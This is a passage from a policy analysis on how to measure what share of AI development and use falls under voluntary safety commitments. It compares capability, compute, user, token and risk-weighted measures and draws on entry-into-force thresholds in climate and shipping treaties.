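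| Will the next dangerous capability first appear under a commitment? | Developers in a narrow frontier band | Chips by user |
| How much harm could uncovered AI do now? | Risk-weighted usage | Developers past a fixed level of capability |
| How many people rely on companies that made the promise? | Deployed users | Inference tokens |
| Is activity moving to developers that didn't make it? | Inference tokens, compared over time | Spending |

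### The case for each match

New dangers tend to appear in the best models first, so a narrow frontier band is the best guide to which developers will meet the next one. A band works better than the single best model because a developer a few points behind may well release the next leader. Chip ownership has been a poor guide to who gets close to the frontier. Moonshot was within 8 points of the top of Epoch AI's index in May 2026, although all Chinese companies together had owned only about 5% of the world's AI computing power five months earlier. A chip count is still worth keeping as an early warning, because a company's chips limit what it could build next, whereas a capability index lists only released models.

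For questions about present harm, the denominator has to be risk-weighted usage. A full answer would also give the total uncovered risk, which can't be determined from the share alone. If uncovered AI carries 20% of the risk and total risk doubles, the uncovered risk also doubles, but coverage stays at 80%.

Nobody has the data for either yet. The best substitute is to choose a level of capability that seems dangerous and count the developers that have reached it. For example, six developers had reached the level of GPT-5 by May 2026, and two of them were outside the commitments. This count shows who could enable serious harm, but not how often anyone tries to cause it, so a publisher shouldn't label it as risk.

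Users are the natural unit for measuring reliance, because reliance is about people. Tokens are a serious alternative because a lawyer who drafts contracts with Claude all day relies on it more than someone who asks it for a recipe, but a token count gives far too much weight to heavy agent use. The share of people who use any covered assistant is a better measure than the share who use only covered ones, since a person who also uses DeepSeek still relies on OpenAI.

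Tokens are better than spending for detecting a shift in activity, because a price cut can make spending fall while use rises. Spending is harder to inflate, though, because customers rarely pay for work they don't want. Differences in how companies count tokens matter less for growth rates, as long as each company keeps counting in the same way. Google's token total grew sevenfold in the year to May 2026, or about 18% a month. OpenAI's API traffic grew by about 20% a month from October to March, as did the traffic of ByteDance's Doubao from December to June. The companies' own counts therefore show no clear sign of work moving from Google and OpenAI to ByteDance. These rates leave out DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, whose models have gained a lot of ground on OpenRouter.

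### Five tests

A denominator can fit the question and still produce a bad figure. The table grades the five candidates on whether they fit the question, whether outsiders can check them, how hard they are to game, how stable they are from one edition to the next, and whether an analyst can split them by country or company.

| Denominator | Tracks the question | Checkable | Hard to game | Stable | Divisible |
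|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability | Good | Good | Fair | Poor | Good |
| Training compute and chips | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Deployed users | Good | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Inference tokens | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Risk-weighted usage | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |

A frontier band identifies the developers most likely to encounter a new danger first, unless the danger comes from a specialised model. Compute does this less well because better methods keep reducing how much compute a given capability requires. The number of users directly measures how many people rely on a company. Token counts rise with activity, but they also rise when models become wordier. Only risk-weighted usage gives a dangerous use more weight than a harmless one.

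Anyone who can buy access to a model can rerun a benchmark on it, so outsiders can check capability scores. They can estimate installed chips from sales and electricity use, but they know little about recent training runs. They mostly have to rely on the companies' own user counts, since audience panels cover only some countries and products. Companies usually report token totals without explaining how they counted them. Governments can test the capabilities that go into a risk weight, but nobody outside the companies knows which permissions customers give their agents.

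Developers can game a capability index by tuning their models to public benchmarks, though private tests detect some of this. Compute is the hardest to game because chips cost far too much to buy just to raise a coverage figure. A company can inflate its user count by including everyone who sees an AI answer above their search results. It can inflate its token count even more easily by having its models generate longer reasoning. If the denominator is weighted by risk, whoever sets the weights can produce almost any result.

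Developers can drop out of a capability band whenever a new model takes the lead. The global chip stock changes slowly, but a threshold for training runs has to move as methods improve. User numbers also change gradually, as long as companies don't switch between weekly and monthly counts. Token totals can jump when a counting method changes, as China's total probably did in June. Risk weights can change sharply with each new generation of models.

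Capability is easy to divide by developer and country because every model on an index has a named developer with a home country. Chips are easy to divide by owner, but Epoch AI has estimates by user for only five developers. Companies rarely publish user counts by country, and several companies can count the same person. Some token totals cover a company and others cover a whole country, but few give both. Risk-weighted usage is the hardest to divide because nobody knows where most copies of an open-weight model run.

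Most of the poor grades for users and tokens come from secrecy. Companies could improve them quickly by publishing their methods and letting an auditor check the totals. Disclosure can't make a capability band stable, because the frontier moves. A publisher can only report results for several dates and band widths.

The purpose of the figure also affects which test matters most. If researchers only want to describe the market, they can accept a token count that a company could inflate. If a government makes the same figure a target, gaming becomes the main concern.

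### How treaties chose

Other fields have faced the same choice between counting members and weighing them, and the Paris Agreement on climate change did both. Under Article 21 (UNFCCC, *Paris Agreement*), the treaty would take effect on the thirtieth day after at least 55 parties, accounting for at least 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions, had joined.

Each condition rules out a different kind of weak treaty. Yeo (2016), in *Paris Agreement on climate change to 'enter into force'*, points out that the first countries to ratify were mainly small island states with negligible emissions. Under a headcount condition alone, such countries could have brought the treaty into force while nearly all emissions stayed outside it. If only emissions had counted, China, the United States, the European Union and Russia could have brought it into force by themselves, since Yeo's figures give them 20%,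 18%, 12% and 8% of the total. The World Resources Institute's *After COP21* found that the other countries couldn't reach 55% of emissions without at least one of those four.

On 21 September 2016, the United Nations (2016) counted 60 countries that had joined, with just over 47.5% of emissions. That satisfied the condition on the number of countries but not the one on emissions, which was met two weeks later when India and the EU joined.

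A weight condition can also let large countries delay a treaty. The earlier Kyoto Protocol also required 55 countries and 55% of emissions, but the percentage covered only industrialised countries' emissions. After the United States withdrew in 2001, the remaining countries took another four years to reach the threshold, according to RMI, an energy research organisation.

For the 55% rule, the Paris Agreement defined total emissions as the latest amounts that countries had reported by the day they adopted it, so nobody could argue later about newer data. But some of the reports were old. Yeo notes that China counted for 20% based on its 2005 emissions, when its actual share was 27% by 2014. For an AI treaty, it would make more sense to fix the method and the list of developers, then update the numbers on a set date each year, because frozen data on a total that grows sevenfold in a year would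 be badly out of date within months.

Shipping conventions usually take effect once a set number of states, with a set share of the world's tonnage, have joined. *Recycling of ships and the Hong Kong Convention*, from the UN's shipping agency (IMO), describes a convention with three conditions: 15 states, 40% of world tonnage, and enough recycling capacity to handle 3% of those states' combined tonnage. The capacity condition stops shipowners' countries from creating duties that no member's recycling yards could help them meet. Almost all ship recycling happens in five countries, so without this condition the convention could easily have covered many ships but very few yards.

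Countries adopted the Hong Kong Convention in 2009, but its three conditions for entry into force weren't all met until June 2023, when Bangladesh and Liberia joined. The members then had 45.91% of world tonnage and recycling capacity equal to 3.31% of their own tonnage. Liberia has a large fleet because many foreign owners register ships there. A country's share of tonnage depends on the rule for attributing ships to countries, much as a share of AI use depends on how that use is attributed. An owner can also remove a ship from the covered total by changing its flag.

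The convention on ballast water, which ships carry for balance and which can spread invasive species, shows how poor data can leave it unclear whether a threshold has been met. To take effect, the convention needed ratification by 30 states with 35% of world shipping tonnage. By November 2015, 47 states had ratified it, and their combined tonnage seemed to be just over 35%. But some of the data was unverified, and industry sources told Seatrade Maritime that the margin might be only 0.02% to 0.03%. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) ordered a check. ECO Magazine's *IMO*, a report on the outcome, gives the verified share as 34.35%, so the convention couldn't take effect even though it had 17 more states than it needed.

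Governments use a similar pair of measures to decide on changes to SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea. Under the procedure in IMO's *Conventions*, most technical amendments take effect automatically unless more than a third of member governments object, or governments with at least half of world tonnage do. An amendment can therefore be blocked by many governments with small fleets or a few with large ones. This procedure has also been much faster than the older one, which required explicit approval. Under the older procedure, no amendment adopted between 1966 and 1973 got enough acceptances to take effect. Seoul signatories could update their commitments in the same way, counting objectors both by number of companies and by share of AI.

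### Pledges and certificates

Countries' net-zero pledges have no threshold to meet, but the people who track them also use several units. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit and colleagues, 2025) reports that 137 of 198 national governments, or 69%, have a net-zero target. Those governments account for 74% of emissions, 77% of GDP and 79% of population. The emissions share matters most for the climate, while the GDP share indicates how much of the economy is under a target. Reporting the shares together keeps readers from mistaking a long list of small countries for global coverage or relying on one favourable unit.

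After the United States dropped its target, coverage fell from the previous year by 13 percentage points for emissions, 16 for GDP and 9 for population. In a count of countries, one country makes up only half a point. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so its exit can't explain the whole 9-point drop in population coverage. Straub and colleagues had also begun to change how they classify countries whose only evidence of a target was membership of an alliance, which may account for some of the rest. Nineteen US states still have their own targets, and including them would raise GDP coverage from 77% to 83%.

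Counting parties can be misleading if the aim is to measure how much of global emissions is covered. According to UN figures in WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026), 154 parties had submitted new climate pledges, which covered about 70% of global emissions. Only 137 had submitted progress reports, but those covered about 85%.

A departure can even make a measure look better. The UN Environment Programme's 2026 emissions report found a smaller gap between what countries had pledged and what their policies would achieve. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) explains that the gap shrank largely because the UN had replaced the American pledge with current American policy in its calculation. The same could happen in AI if a signatory with a poor record left and the publisher then measured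 compliance only among the remaining signatories.

The Copper Mark, a certification scheme for copper producers, reports its coverage by production volume. Its 54 certified sites and companies include ten of the twenty largest copper mines, and it says over 30% of all mined copper comes from certified sites. Weighting by volume means the scheme can't raise its figure much by certifying small mines. Volume works well here because a tonne of copper is nearly the same product everywhere and CRU, an outside data company, tracks production. Tokens are not such a uniform product, and no outside data company tracks their production.

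### One index or several figures

The argument for combining the AI measures into one index is that journalists and ministers tend to repeat a single number, and if the publisher doesn't choose it, someone with a stake in the answer will. With separate figures, a signatory can quote 100% for the best model and a critic can quote 34% for tokens, both from the same publication. The choice of figure matters more for AI than for net zero, where the three shares differ by only 5 points.

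An index still requires that choice, though, because someone has to set the weights. With coverage at 71% for the 10-point capability band, 38% for chips by user, 71% for users and 34% for tokens, an equally weighted index is 54%. Giving capability 70% of the weight and the others 10% each raises the index to 64%, while giving tokens the 70% lowers it to 42%. Publishing the weights would let experts see this, but few people who read a headline would look them up.

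An index can also hide changes. If the share of users covered rose by 20 points while the share of tokens covered fell by 20, an equally weighted index wouldn't move, even though much work would have shifted to developers outside the commitments. And a mixture of one quarter chips and one quarter users doesn't answer any practical question.

The publisher should report a short set of separate figures: one for the frontier band, one for users, one for tokens and, until someone can measure risk, one for developers past a fixed level of capability. It should put them side by side in the same order every time and state the question each one answers. People will still quote the figure they like, but anyone who checks the source will see the others.

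### A double threshold for AI

A treaty threshold sets when obligations begin. The Seoul commitments don't need one, because each company's promise applied as soon as it signed. A threshold would be useful for a promise that companies are reluctant to make alone. Suppose the promise were to verify a customer's identity before letting that customer run agents that can change other computer systems. The first companies to do this could lose customers to rivals that don't, so they might agree only if the duty began once enough of the market had joined.

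Tokens are a reasonable weight for this promise because the concern is where the work goes. The duty could take effect once at least 8 of the 13 leading developers, together handling at least 55% of inference tokens, have joined. The minimum number of developers would stop a few large companies from setting terms for everyone, and the minimum token share would stop eight companies with little traffic from triggering a duty that leaves most activity uncovered.

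If the current Seoul signatories joined first, they would account for 7 of the 13 developers and either 34% or 54% of tokens, depending on the estimate of China's total, so they would meet neither condition. Adding ByteDance alone would raise the count to 8 and the token share above 55% under either estimate.

If Moonshot joined instead, the count would also reach 8, but whether the token condition was met would depend on which Chinese total is used. Moonshot would plausibly be able to add the 5 or 6 trillion tokens a day needed under the lower total, but not the roughly 150 trillion needed under the reported one. Companies would then be arguing about whether a duty had begun when the answer depended on a number that nobody can verify, much as in the ballast water case but with a far larger error.

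A double threshold is therefore a good design, but token data can't yet support it. Companies that wanted one soon could appoint an auditor to count tokens by a common method before anyone signed. They could also adapt the third condition of the ship-recycling convention and require enough capacity to carry out the checks before the duty to do them began.

### What a published figure should state

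Anyone who publishes a coverage figure should give at least six pieces of information:

- The regime, since a company may have signed in Seoul but not in Paris, or the reverse.
- The rule for counting a developer as covered, including who gets the credit for a model that another company hosts. Straub and colleagues, for instance, count net-zero targets that governments have only proposed as well as those in law.
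- The unit, such as developers, weekly users or tokens, with a note on whether tokens include cached input.
- The set, meaning which developers, models or uses are in the total. A reader should be able to tell whether recommender systems and small models are included.
- The date of the data, which may be much earlier than the date of publication. The Copper Mark does this by stating that its figures use production from 2022.
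- The range that other reasonable choices and errors in the data could produce.

On 29 May 2026, seven developers had models of their own that scored within 10 points of the best on Epoch AI's index, and five of the seven (71%) were on the UK government's list of Seoul signatories. A narrower band or a newer score for DeepSeek could change that share to anywhere from 63% to 100%.
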